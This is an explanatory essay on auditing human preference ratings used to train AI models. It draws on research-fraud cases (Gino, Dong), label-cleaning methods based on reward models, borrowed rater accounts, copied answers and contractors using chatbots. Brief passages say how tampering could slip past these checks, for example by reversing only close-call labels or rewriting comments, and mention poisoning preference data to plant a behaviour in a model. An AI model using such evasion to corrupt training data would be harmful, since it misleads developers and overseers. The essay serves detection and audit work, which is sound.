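| A burst of changes in one direction | Somebody raised scores to meet the target | A script corrected a scale that was the wrong way round | Whether every affected rating changed |

If the manager deletes six 1s from the batch of 200, the export has 194 rows and six missing identifiers, which is unremarkable if raters normally skip about 3% of tasks. An auditor can look up the missing identifiers in the raw record. If all six belong to 1s, chance is a very poor explanation, because six ratings picked at random from the original 200 would all be 1s about once in 400 million attempts. The software fault described earlier, which stores a skipped question as a 1, would still be a good explanation.

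An auditor should also compare scores that have impossible times with the same rater's other scores. If all of a rater's scores are recorded 40 seconds before the outputs appear, the computer's clock is probably wrong, and a difference of exactly one hour suggests a time-zone error. But if only 12 of the rater's 50 scores have impossible times and all 12 are 5s, the auditor should find out how those scores entered the system.

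Suppose the log shows eighteen scores rising by a point within four minutes, after the batch closed. The changes may have a common cause, such as a reviewer finding that a rater misread one instruction, so tampering can't be inferred just from the low probability of all eighteen rising by chance (about 1 in 262,000 if each change were equally likely to go up or down). The point where the changes stop is more useful evidence. A reviewer correcting a misreading should change every affected rating, whatever the resulting average, while somebody adjusting the batch to reach a total of 800 can stop once it gets there.

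The times can also expose a problem even when nobody has edited a score. Suppose the first 180 ratings in a batch of 200 average 3.90. The last twenty must then average 4.9 to bring the batch to exactly 4.00. If honest ratings followed the vendor's usual proportions of each score, twenty of them would average that high in fewer than one in a million batches. Either somebody chose the last scores with the target in mind or those tasks differed in some way, such as having much easier prompts.

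Outsiders often can't make these checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the preference datasets available for analysis often include times but do not reliably include rater identifiers. These datasets also often lack records of breaks and workload, and detailed records of who received which task.

### Runs tests and honest drift

A *runs test* checks whether high and low scores are mixed together as randomly as they should be. The auditor puts the ratings in the order in which raters saved them and marks each as high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3). A run is an unbroken series of the same mark, so high, high, low, high contains three runs. With *a* high and *b* low ratings in random order, the expected number of runs is

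1 + 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

If twenty high and twenty low ratings are in random order, they form 21 runs on average, where a run is an unbroken series of high or low ratings. Twelve or fewer runs would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, and so would thirty or more. A manager who raises a block of neighbouring scores may create too few runs. Somebody inventing ratings may switch between high and low too often in an effort to look random, which creates too many runs.

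The runs test requires the original order, because sorting by score leaves only two runs in any file. It also assumes ratings are independent, so a group of difficult prompts sent together or a strict rater's long session can produce too few runs. An auditor should test each rater separately, preferably on tasks the platform assigned in random order.

Even then, a person's standard can change during a session. A tired rater may stop checking facts and give more 5s. A rater who has just discovered a common error may start to notice it everywhere and give fewer 5s. A mediocre answer may also look good after three terrible ones. All of these can produce long runs without anyone altering a score.

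Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distress could have a similar effect. They use a standard model in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B measure how much the rater values each answer. Their addition is to let those values depend on the rater's state. If A leads by 0.8 when a rater is rested, the rater will choose it 69% of the time. If strain turns that into a deficit of 0.2, the figure falls to 45%. A dataset collected half in each state would show a preference of 57%, which describes neither.

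Random changes in raters' state would mostly average out over many ratings. But if a whole team reads disturbing material for weeks, its members' judgements may shift in the same direction. Collecting more ratings from them would not remove this bias, and checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test. They say most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less direct evidence about people who rank answers.

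If the raw record and the export agree, editing between the two cannot explain a long run of high scores. The repeated items described earlier can then show whether the raters' standards have changed. Honest drift would stop when the average reaches the target only by coincidence.

### Innocent disorder and erased traces

Some files are out of order because of how people put them together. A clerk typing in paper forms may enter them in whatever order they come. A coordinator may sort a file and then add thirteen late ratings at the bottom. Late additions usually form a block at the end, while edited values can appear anywhere. However, late additions can also be scattered if a coordinator inserts them by hand. Software can also sort numbers as text, which puts 100 before 20.

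In the creativity study, Uri and colleagues thought it implausible that somebody had entered the rows in that order, because the data came from Qualtrics, a survey platform that by default sorts responses by time. An auditor needs to know how the rating platform sorts its data before calling an order impossible.

Ordering anomalies also occur outside the Gino case. In *Ferret*, which describes a tool for inspecting data tables, Devin reports collecting datasets from retracted papers and finding several kinds of suspicious pattern, including almost perfectly sorted lists. He had also seen suspicious patterns that proved harmless, and he argues that a human investigator has to consider how people collected the data and may need to ask them about it.

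This evidence is easy to destroy. If the manager sorts the file by identifier after changing the scores, the six 5s no longer have 2s on either side. Saving it as a CSV, a plain-text table, discards any calculation history, which is why Uri and colleagues could not use calcChain on the creativity study. Many honest people do both before sending a file, so a sorted CSV is not a sign of tampering, though it may still contain altered scores.

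When an anomaly survives, an auditor can use it to predict what the original data will show. Uri and colleagues told Harvard which Qualtrics file to obtain, which cells to check and what values it would find there if they were right. An auditor of ratings can likewise write down the suspect rows and their expected original scores before asking the vendor for the raw record. If the record shows that row 15 was always a 5, the suspicion about that row was wrong.

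## Ratings that contradict the evidence recorded with them

Sorting a file removes the clues in its row order but keeps each score on the same row as the rater's comment explaining it. A manager who raises a 2 to a 5 may forget to change a comment such as "two of the three dates are wrong," any separate scores for accuracy or tone, or the transcript of the conversation the rater was judging. An auditor can use whatever the manager left unchanged to estimate the original score.

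The best-documented example is the networking study by Gino, Kouchaki and Casciaro (2020), which Harvard later examined. Gino denies altering data, and the court rulings so far have not decided whether she committed misconduct.

### Positive words beside negative ratings

The study had 599 online participants. One group wrote about a hope or aspiration (the promotion group), another about a duty or obligation (the prevention group), and a control group about their usual evening. All of them then imagined making professional contacts at a social event and rated from 1 to 7 how dirty, tainted, inauthentic, ashamed, wrong, unnatural and impure it made them feel. The researchers averaged the seven ratings into an impurity score. The published scores were higher in the prevention group than in the promotion group, as the researchers had predicted. Participants also listed a few words describing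 their feelings about the event, but the paper reported no analysis of these words.

In *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) reported that 92 people in the control group had given every item a 1, which is unsurprising if they saw nothing wrong with networking. Far fewer people in the prevention group had done so, and an unusual number had given all 2s or all 3s. The promotion group had many all-1 rows and no very high scores. The bloggers suspected that somebody had raised the scores in all-1 rows in the prevention group and lowered high scores in the promotion group.

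To test this, they had three online workers, who did not know the hypothesis or which group anyone was in, rate each person's words from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Uri and colleagues then fitted a curve relating these ratings to the impurity scores, leaving out the suspicious all-2 and all-3 rows. The words in those rows were much more positive than the curve predicted, and about as positive as the words of people who had given all 1s elsewhere.

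The correlation between impurity scores and positive words was also weakest in the prevention group, where they suspected the most changes. It was −0.20 in that group, compared with −0.56 in the control group and −0.49 in the promotion group.

The evidence about the promotion group was weaker. Uri and colleagues selected participants who gave the most favourable answer to every impurity item and to four questions about their future networking. In the promotion group, 8 of the 38 participants selected had described the event in negative words, including one who wrote "Gross, phony, supercilious, unpleasant, disingenuous." In the other two groups combined, 1 of 22 had done so. A difference at least this large in the suspected direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the bloggers called this evidence tentative.

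Finally, they compared the groups on the words alone. The prevention group's words were more positive than the promotion group's (5.14 against 4.74, p = 0.026), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Uri and colleagues could not explain the reversal and said it might be due to chance. The reversal is weaker evidence than the mismatches, because an experiment can affect one measure of people's feelings and not another.

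### What the survey platform's file contained

Harvard's investigators later obtained the study's file from Gino's account on Qualtrics, the survey platform. The file had no participant numbers, but Uri and colleagues point out that people's essays and reflections were distinctive enough to identify their rows. The forensic firm could therefore match each row in the posted file to the same person's row in the Qualtrics file.

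*Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023) includes interview transcripts with the number of rows that differed in each group. Simmons used the firm's tables to work out how the impurity ratings differed.

| Group | Rows with any difference | Rows with different impurity ratings | Impurity ratings in the posted file |
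|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 40 | 16 | Lower |
| Prevention | 128 | 88 | Higher |
| Control | 0 | 0 | Same |

Of the 88 prevention rows, 58 had all 1s on the platform and all 2s in the posted file. Another 18 had all 1s on the platform and all 3s in the posted file, and these were the group's only all-3 rows. The remaining 12 rose to higher values. In the promotion group, all 16 rows went from high ratings to very low ones. If the platform's file is the original, Uri and colleagues had correctly inferred both kinds of change.

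But the bloggers had found only some of the differences between the files. Another 64 rows differed only in the answers to the questions about future networking. The bloggers had used those answers to identify the enthusiasts in the promotion group, without knowing that some of the answers differed from the platform's file. An auditor who checks one score against another can make the same mistake, because two scores can still match if somebody has changed both.

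One of Gino's co-authors told the committee in an interview that Gino might have pointed Harvard to the wrong dataset, because the differences were so large and she collected dozens of datasets every year. The matching essays make that very unlikely. The co-author also doubted that anyone faking data would replace varied answers with identical ones. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the promotion group, but most of the affected prevention rows had identical answers in both files.

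### Which file is the original?

Comparing two files shows where they differ, but not which one was changed. Gino suggested that the posted file might be the true one and that someone had edited the data on Qualtrics after publication. In her written response to Harvard, which Simmons quotes, she said that "tampering by a motivated third party cannot and should not be ruled out."

Every difference between the two files made the published result stronger in the posted file. This doesn't show which file was altered, because the same pattern would appear if someone had changed the posted file to create the result or changed the other file to erase it.

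The participants' words are the same in both files, so they can help show which ratings are original. Participant 538 wrote that the event felt "dirty." This person's impurity ratings are all 7s on the platform and all 1s in the posted file. Across the 104 rows where the impurity ratings differ between the files, Simmons found that people with higher impurity ratings on the platform had written more negative words, as one would expect. In the posted file, people with higher impurity ratings had written fewer negative words.

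If the posted file is the original, many people gave ratings that contradicted their own words, and an intruder then changed those ratings to match the words. A much simpler explanation is that somebody changed the ratings in the posted file and left the words alone, though an intruder could in principle have read every answer and chosen suitable scores. Simmons had an interest in this conclusion because Gino was suing him, but he published the data and code, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

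Gino told the committee that she had shared her Qualtrics login with collaborators and assistants and had kept the same password for 12 years. The committee found that she had provided no evidence of anyone entering the account to falsify data, according to The Harvard Crimson. Poets&Quants' *What Harvard Business School's Investigation Report on Francesca Gino Failed to Reveal* (2024) reports that she had been unable to obtain the account's sign-in and activity logs. Because she could not search those logs, her lack of evidence for an intruder is weaker evidence that there was none.

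Gino also suggested that a research assistant had made mistakes while cleaning the data, though she found this less plausible than an intruder. In the interview, Amabile and colleagues argued that an assistant's mistakes could not explain the differences, because Gino would have analysed and posted the same faulty data. This seems wrong, because if the assistant had worked on a downloaded copy, the file on Qualtrics would have stayed correct and would differ from the one Gino posted. Simmons argues more convincingly that 168 honest mistakes would be unlikely to favour the hypothesis so strongly.

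A similar dispute could arise over AI ratings if a vendor claimed that its export was right and the platform's record was wrong. If the comments are the same in both files, an auditor can check which file's scores fit them better.

### Predicting scores from written reasons

An auditor can adapt this method to any batch in which raters explain their scores. The steps below for extending it to AI ratings are based on reasoning.

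1. Mix the batch's comments with comments from other batches. Remove the scores, the raters' names and anything that reveals which batches passed.
2. Give two or three people the comments and the rating guidelines, and ask them what score each writer probably gave. Do not show them the AI outputs, or they may judge those instead of the comments.
3. Use ratings that the vendor could not have edited to find out what score usually goes with each prediction.
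4. Flag the rows in which the recorded score is further from the usual one than a limit fixed in advance.
5. Count how many flagged scores are too high and how many are too low, and compare the split with that in the reference ratings.

The direction of a mismatch matters because honest raters also produce mismatches. They may click the wrong number, write sarcastically, or change the score without rewriting the comment, and few of these errors are related to the target.

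Suppose the readers flag ten rows in a batch of 200 that averages exactly 4.00, and nine of the ten scores are too high for their comments. If honest mismatches were equally likely to be too high or too low, nine or more of the ten would be too high about 1% of the time. But raters often mention only faults, so a comment like "one typo" may accompany an honest 5. If 70% of the flagged scores in the reference are also too high, the chance of nine or more rises to 15%, which makes the result unsurprising.

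The auditor can also replace the nine scores with the readers' predictions and recalculate the average. If the batch now fails, those nine scores were enough to decide the result, but this doesn't show that anyone changed them. Comparing batches that narrowly passed with the same vendor's other batches would be more informative. If high scores with critical comments were unusually common only in the narrow passes, the raters' writing habits would be hard to accept as the explanation, because they should affect all the batches alike.

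This check finds large changes more easily than small ones, because a reader can seldom tell a comment written for a 3 from one written for a 4. When a manager raised six 2s to 5s in the earlier batch averaging 3.91, the test of the counts caught it only about a quarter of the time, but the comments written for those 2s should clearly conflict with the 5s.

An auditor can still look for small changes by averaging over many comments, as Uri and colleagues did with the all-2 rows. If the manager raises eighteen 3s to 4s instead, the batch has 82 fours. Suppose readers' predictions average 0.8 points lower for real 3s than for real 4s, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. The eighteen altered rows would then lower the average prediction for the 4s by about 0.18, or twice its standard error. That would be modest evidence of a problem and would not identify the altered rows.

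Software can read more comments than people can, but an auditor should test it first. Uri and colleagues first scored the words with a sentiment-analysis program, then switched to human readers after finding that it rated "Wow, liar, false, delusional, braggart" as slightly positive. The program's errors did little harm in that study, since its scores correlated at 0.81 with the human ones and led to the same conclusions, but they could do more harm in a batch where the case depends on nine comments.

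Missing comments also limit the check. Some platforms might ask for a comment only when a score is low. On those platforms, an honest 5 has no comment to check it against, but a 5 with a comment is suspicious because the platform should not have asked for one. The check fails if the manager rewrites the comments as well as the scores, or if a chatbot wrote the comments.

### Sub-scores, choices and other people's ratings

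If the platform calculates an overall score from scores for accuracy, completeness and tone, an auditor can check the overall score by repeating the calculation. For example, if the overall score should be the rounded average, sub-scores of 2, 2 and 3 give a 2, so a recorded 5 is an error or an edit. A software update can also cause such errors if it changes the formula partway through a project and the earlier rows are not recalculated.

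When raters choose the overall score themselves, it can reasonably differ from what the sub-scores suggest. For example, a rater may give a 1 to a fluent, complete answer that contains one dangerous instruction. The auditor therefore needs reference ratings to learn how often overall scores differ from the sub-scores, and in which direction.

Identical sub-scores are also worth checking, because typing one number across a row is an easy way to edit it. In the networking study, 76 of the 88 affected prevention rows had all 2s or all 3s in the posted file. A careless rater can produce the same pattern by choosing the same score for every item, so the comments are again better evidence.

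Changes to preference choices are easier to see than changes to scores. A manager can move a score by one point, but can change a choice between two answers only by reversing it, so the rater's recorded reason then supports the other answer. Suppose a new model wins 212 of 400 comparisons and needs 220 to reach a 55% target. If a manager reverses eight losses, those eight choices will favour the new model while the reasons recorded with them support the old one. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either model, eight mistakes would all favour the new one about once in 256 cases.

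The usual innocent explanation for a rating that contradicts the rater's comment is a display fault, in which the interface shuffles the answers and then records the wrong order. Comments about "answer A" then refer to the answer recorded as B. This fault should reverse wins as well as losses and affect every comparison in the same session. An auditor can check for it by looking for details in the comments that fit only one of the answers.

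When ratings have no comments, an auditor can compare them with other raters' scores. If three people rate each output, the auditor can subtract the average of the other two from each person's score. A generous rater will be above the others nearly everywhere, so the useful sign is a change in that gap. If a rater usually scores 0.3 points above colleagues but 1.5 points above them in batches that narrowly passed, the rater's scores in those batches would be worth checking against the raw record. The comparison is weaker if raters can see one another's scores, or if the manager has changed two of the three.

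### How software finds mislabelled preferences

AI developers already use software to look for wrong labels in preference data, mainly to train better models. Much of it relies on reward models. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, the *margin* is

*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂),

where *r* is the reward model's score. A negative margin means that the model favours the answer the rater rejected. Under the standard formula given earlier for the probability of a choice, a margin of −2 means that the model expected the recorded choice only 12% of the time.

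Another method compares each label with scores from several reward models. For example, six models might score both answers, and the software would flag the label if at least four scored the rejected answer higher. Using several models reduces the effect of any single model's quirks, although models trained on similar data can share a bias.

*Influence functions* estimate how each training label affects a model's errors on a small set of trusted examples. For a training pair *z* and a trusted pair *v*, the estimate is

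−∇*L*(*v*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the model's error on a pair, ∇*L* gives the direction of parameter change that increases that error fastest, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight would make the model worse at predicting *v*. Labels with high totals across the trusted set are candidates for removal. *H* is too large to calculate in full for a big model, so developers approximate it. The result also depends heavily on whose preferences are in the trusted set.

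In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data, not including influence functions, on four datasets, some labeled by humans and some by language models. They trained the same model on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. Removing the pairs that a majority of six reward models flagged as mislabeled gave the most consistent improvement. The table gives the average scores for this method and for a variant that reversed the flagged labels instead.

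| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the flagged labels made the model worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, although it should have helped if most of those labels had simply been the wrong way round. Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions, along with some correct labels. Removing a pair can therefore improve training even when the rater chose correctly, so the improvement doesn't show that the label was wrong.

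The researchers acknowledge that they had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many bad labels the methods missed or how many good ones they flagged. They judged success partly by another reward model's scores and partly by GPT-4o's comparisons of answers, which agreed well with human judgements on a sample of 50. Neither measure would necessarily detect the loss of a view that most people and most models don't share.

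### Why an unusual label is not a false one

All these methods compare a rater's choice with what other people or models would choose. If 30% of people prefer blunt answers, a good reward model will predict the majority's choice, and the software may flag every honest label from that 30%. Close calls cause a similar problem. Yeh and Li found that a language-model judge and the voting method usually disagreed about a label when the two answers were of similar quality, and people can reasonably differ on those answers too.

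Some methods flag a fixed share of the labels, even in a perfect dataset. One that Yeh and Li tested trains eight reward models on the dataset, averages their margins for each label, and treats the labels with the lowest 10% to 40% of averages as wrong. Because the models train on the same data they check, they can also learn from the tampering. If a manager has reversed many labels to favour longer answers, the models may come to prefer length and flag the remaining honest labels.

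Even fairly accurate software would flag mostly honest labels. Suppose a manager has reversed 10 labels out of 1,000, and the software flags 90% of the reversed labels and 20% of the honest ones. Only 9 of the roughly 207 flagged labels will be reversed. All 9 favour the new model, but the number of the 198 honest labels that favour it will typically vary by about 7 by chance, so the extra 9 would not stand out. A manager who reverses only close calls will be even harder to catch, because the software makes no confident predictions for those labels to contradict.

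Comparing a rating with the rater's own written reason is fairer. Someone who chooses the blunt answer and writes "gets straight to the point" has an unusual preference, but the rating matches the reason. The software could still suggest which reasons reviewers should read first, as long as they also read a random sample to learn how often ordinary labels contradict their reasons.

Neither check can establish intent. A choice that contradicts its reason may come from a misclick, a display fault, a manager seeking a higher win rate, or someone poisoning the data to plant a behaviour in the model. To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know who last changed the label, when, and whether they could see the running total.

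## Ratings from raters who did not do the work

A label's edit history cannot reveal that the label was already false when the platform first saved it. *The Impersonator* (Simonsohn, 2024) describes such a case, in a psychology study claiming that people feel less at risk of infection in darker rooms. Simonsohn and an anonymous reader suspected fabrication and got access to the original survey on Qualtrics. Its data matched the data the researchers had posted perfectly, although the two had expected differences. Qualtrics marks any answer that somebody edits on its server, and these answers had no marks. Simonsohn concluded that somebody had entered false answers while the study was supposedly running.

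Comparing the raw record with the export would miss ratings from raters who did not do the work. The rater may not exist, a real rater may copy a colleague or click at random, or a rater may hand the task to an AI system. An auditor has to look for each case differently, because each leaves different traces and has different innocent explanations.

### Invented and borrowed raters

In each session of the darkness study, two students and an actor were supposed to sit down together and fill in the survey on separate computers. The actor coughed to make the students worry about infection. Simonsohn compared the three waves of sessions. The first two found no effect, and the third produced the published result.

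| | First two waves | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Start times within a session | Median gap of 0 seconds | Considerable gaps |
| Order in which the three people started | Varied | Identical in the last 15 sessions |
| Correlation between the two students' completion times | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| The two students' answers | Uncorrelated | Highly correlated |
| Fastest change of person at one computer | 245 seconds | 4 seconds |

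He inferred that one person had moved between the three computers, answering as both students and the actor. In one session, the actor's survey began only after both students had finished theirs, which is inconsistent with the actor being there to cough beside them.

Correlated answers could have an innocent cause, such as people who come in the morning worrying more about flu. If so, a student's answers should also resemble those from the session just before. Simonsohn found that the previous session's answers did not significantly predict a student's answers, while those of the other student in the same session still predicted them strongly. The authors and the journal's editor had agreed to retract the paper in 2018. The University of Toronto later revoked the doctorate of one author, Ping Dong, after finding it likely that she had fabricated data in her thesis. Her co-author had no part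 in collecting or analysing the study's data.

A coordinator who logs in as several raters in turn could leave similar traces in a rating log. But raters who share an office also start together, take breaks together and use the same network address. Simonsohn's comparison was persuasive because he had two earlier waves from the same laboratory. An auditor should likewise compare a suspicious week with the same team's ordinary weeks.

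Repeated odd answers are another trace. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*, examined a study in which 491 Harvard students wrote an essay for or against their own opinion and then rated how desirable they found cleaning products. Asked for their year in school, 20 students apparently answered "Harvard", all within 35 rows of one another. Of these 20, everyone who had argued against their own opinion gave the products the highest possible average, 7.0, while all but one of the others gave low ratings. The bloggers concluded that somebody had altered these rows. Gino, a co-author of the study, denies falsifying data.

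Raters' comments can contain the same kind of repetition, such as one unusual misspelling in work from five supposedly different people. But raters also pick up wording from guidelines, and a hundred honest raters may write "accurate but verbose" because their training used that phrase. The "Harvard" rows were suspicious not only because of their wording but also because they were close together and strongly favoured the hypothesis.

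Sometimes someone other than the account holder does the rating. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers of accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. A contact in Kenya tried to open an account using a reporter's supposed Spanish identity, and hid his location with a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary home connection. In another test, workers offered to do the rating for a share of the account holder's pay. One man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up did the work.

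Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to Briefly's summary of the investigation, *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it.

A rating from a borrowed account counts as fabricated, but it may still be a careful judgement. The harm depends on what the client paid for. A careful rater in Nairobi using a borrowed account can't supply the views of Spanish speakers in Spain, but may still check a mathematical proof well.

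Shared devices, sudden changes in writing style and several accounts with the same working hours can be signs of borrowed accounts. They can also have innocent causes, such as a family sharing a computer or a rater moving abroad. Before removing an account holder, the platform can ask them to explain or to do a short task live.

### Random clicks and copied answers

A rater who clicks at random agrees with colleagues about as often as chance predicts. So does an honest rater with unusual taste, at least on some tasks. The repeated items described earlier help tell them apart, because the honest rater tends to make the same choice twice. If a platform repeats 20 preference pairs, a rater who clicks at random will match their own earlier choice about ten times, and has only a 0.6% chance of matching 16 or more. The platform should swap the two answers' positions on the second showing, so that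 a rater who always clicks the left-hand side will contradict themselves on every pair.

Raters who copy from each other agree too often. Suppose two raters who don't copy score the same 30 outputs, with an independent 40% chance of agreeing on each. The probability that they match on all 30 is 0.4³⁰, or about 1 in 10¹². Even among the 499,500 possible pairs in a project with 1,000 raters, such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

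But real ratings aren't independent in this way. Two generous raters might each give a 5 to 90% of outputs and a 4 to the rest. Even if they choose which outputs get a 4 separately, they will agree on 82% of items and match on all 30 about once in 385 times. Average agreement among all the project's raters could still be 40%. Clear-cut outputs also raise agreement, because nearly everyone gives a gibberish answer a 1.

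A coordinator who copies one rater's work into another's account may change a few scores to hide it, so an auditor needs to look for near-duplicates as well as exact ones. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2016) proposed a rule for opinion surveys that pairs each respondent with the one whose answers are most similar and calculates the percentage of questions on which the two match. They argued, from simulations and established survey programmes, that honest people should very rarely match on more than 85% of a substantial questionnaire. When they applied the rule to more than 1,000 international surveys, about one in five appeared to contain a substantial amount of duplicated data.

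Katie Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016), at the Pew Research Center, replied in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*. They used further simulations and real surveys to show that honest data can also contain matches above 85%. No single cutoff can suit every questionnaire, because a respondent's highest match with anyone else depends on the number of questions, possible answers and respondents, and on how alike the respondents are. A larger survey gives each respondent more chances to match someone closely, and a population that broadly agrees about religion will produce many high matches on questions about religion.

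When applied to AI ratings, the rule could often wrongly flag raters as copiers. The generous raters exceed 85% if they match on at least 26 of the 30 outputs, which they will do about 35% of the time without copying. The rule would also miss a copier who changed six of the 30 scores, since the match would fall to 80%.

An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious pair with all the other pairs in the same project:

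1. Calculate the match rate for every pair of raters who scored enough of the same outputs. With 100 raters, there are up to 4,950 pairs.
2. Work out the rate to expect for each pair, given how generous each rater is and how other people scored those outputs.
3. Look for pairs whose excess over that expected rate is far larger than anyone else's.
4. Read those raters' comments and compare the times at which they saved their scores.

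Matches on unusual answers deserve more weight. If everyone else gave an output a 4 or 5, two raters who both gave it a 1 are less likely to have matched by chance than two who both gave it a 5. But the two who gave it a 1 may have noticed a dangerous instruction that the others missed, so the auditor should also read the output.

In many AI projects, raters have too few outputs in common for this check. If two raters share only five outputs and have a 40% chance of agreeing on each, they will match on all five about 1% of the time. Among 4,950 such pairs, about 50 would match perfectly by chance. A client that wants to test for copying should have the platform assign some of the same outputs to multiple raters.

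Auditors can compare comments in a similar way. One common method breaks each comment into overlapping groups of three words, then divides the number of groups two comments share by the number of distinct groups across both. "Two of the three dates are wrong" and "two of the three dates are incorrect" share four of six groups, a similarity of 0.67. Again, the auditor needs to know how similar comments normally are, since people who describe the same factual error tend to use the same words.

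*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for copied blocks of answers in Chicago school tests. If a teacher fills in the same answers for many pupils, their answer sheets will share an improbable string. Jacob and Levitt first estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and other test results. In each classroom, they then looked for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions. They also measured how strongly answers within the class were correlated, whether certain questions accounted for most of the correlation, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

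A good lesson can also produce identical correct answers, so Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms that had both suspicious answer strings and unusually large gains that faded the following year, as expected if the pupils had never learned the material. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year. Few methods that an auditor might borrow from other fields have been tested as directly as this one. In 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms to check it. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms identified as probable cheaters, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious strings kept their gains.

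For AI ratings, the equivalent would be a coordinator who pastes the same block of scores under several names. But short blocks also repeat by chance. If 100 honest raters independently scored the same 30 outputs, with scores in the proportions from the earlier example (38% fives, 32% fours and so on), the auditor should expect about five places where two raters share eight scores in a row. The expected number of places where three raters share such a block is only about 0.02. Both numbers would be higher if the outputs obviously differed in quality, so here too the auditor needs to allow for how everyone else scored them.

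### Handing the task to an AI system

Cox obtained internal documents from contracting work for OpenAI, including instructions for people who review other contractors' ratings. Reviewers may not use AI detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI for their own reviews, even for grammar or translation. They also may not reveal what made them suspicious, because contractors could use that information to hide the signs. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as frequent em dashes, and very fast work.

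Two of the three contractors who described these projects to Cox said people had lost work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time." Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using AI and that it removes anyone it confirms has used it. OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

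These accounts show that some contractors used AI, but they are a poor guide to how many did. One of Cox's sources said that contractors who post work in a chat channel and ask "Is this AI?" are usually told yes. Nobody in the channel can check that answer. A careful rater who likes em dashes, or who uses stock phrases when writing in a second language, may be wrongly suspected of using AI.

Scale AI had similar trouble earlier but reportedly took the opposite view of detectors. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation. Internal documents described large amounts of gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning in a programme for training Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. The company advised supervisors to check entries with the detector ZeroGPT. Former contractors said that many spammers still got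 paid and that some came back using VPNs after the company caught them. Scale said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before anything reached customers.

Scale's own records also suggest that it banned some workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets, found by Business Insider, in which the company labelled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned." The documents show that false positives happen in this kind of work, but not how often.

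None of these reports describes anyone aiming for a particular average. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites work finding that language models' survey answers tend to be more positive and less varied than people's. If the same is true when models score other models' outputs, a few workers who use chatbots to rate could raise the average of a batch's ratings and reduce their spread.

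### How common AI assistance is

Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise text. This was the first such estimate to draw wide attention, but it is now old, and summarising is unusually tempting to hand over to a model.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence because the researchers could see what workers asked ChatGPT. They linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a research platform, to the times of 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. Its classifications agreed reasonably well with human ones on a sample of 100 submissions.

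About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over the period. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's optional detector doesn't examine these because it screens only open-ended questions.

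Using AI made almost no difference to whether workers were paid. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Among the submissions with a payment decision, 60 had a chat history showing that the instructions banned AI, and researchers approved all 60.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should push the figure up, and the count includes cases where the study may have allowed assistance. But three quarters of the sample also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues could not see. AI use rose with pay and task length, and some work for OpenAI reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. The 1% figure may not apply to people who rate chatbot answers all day.

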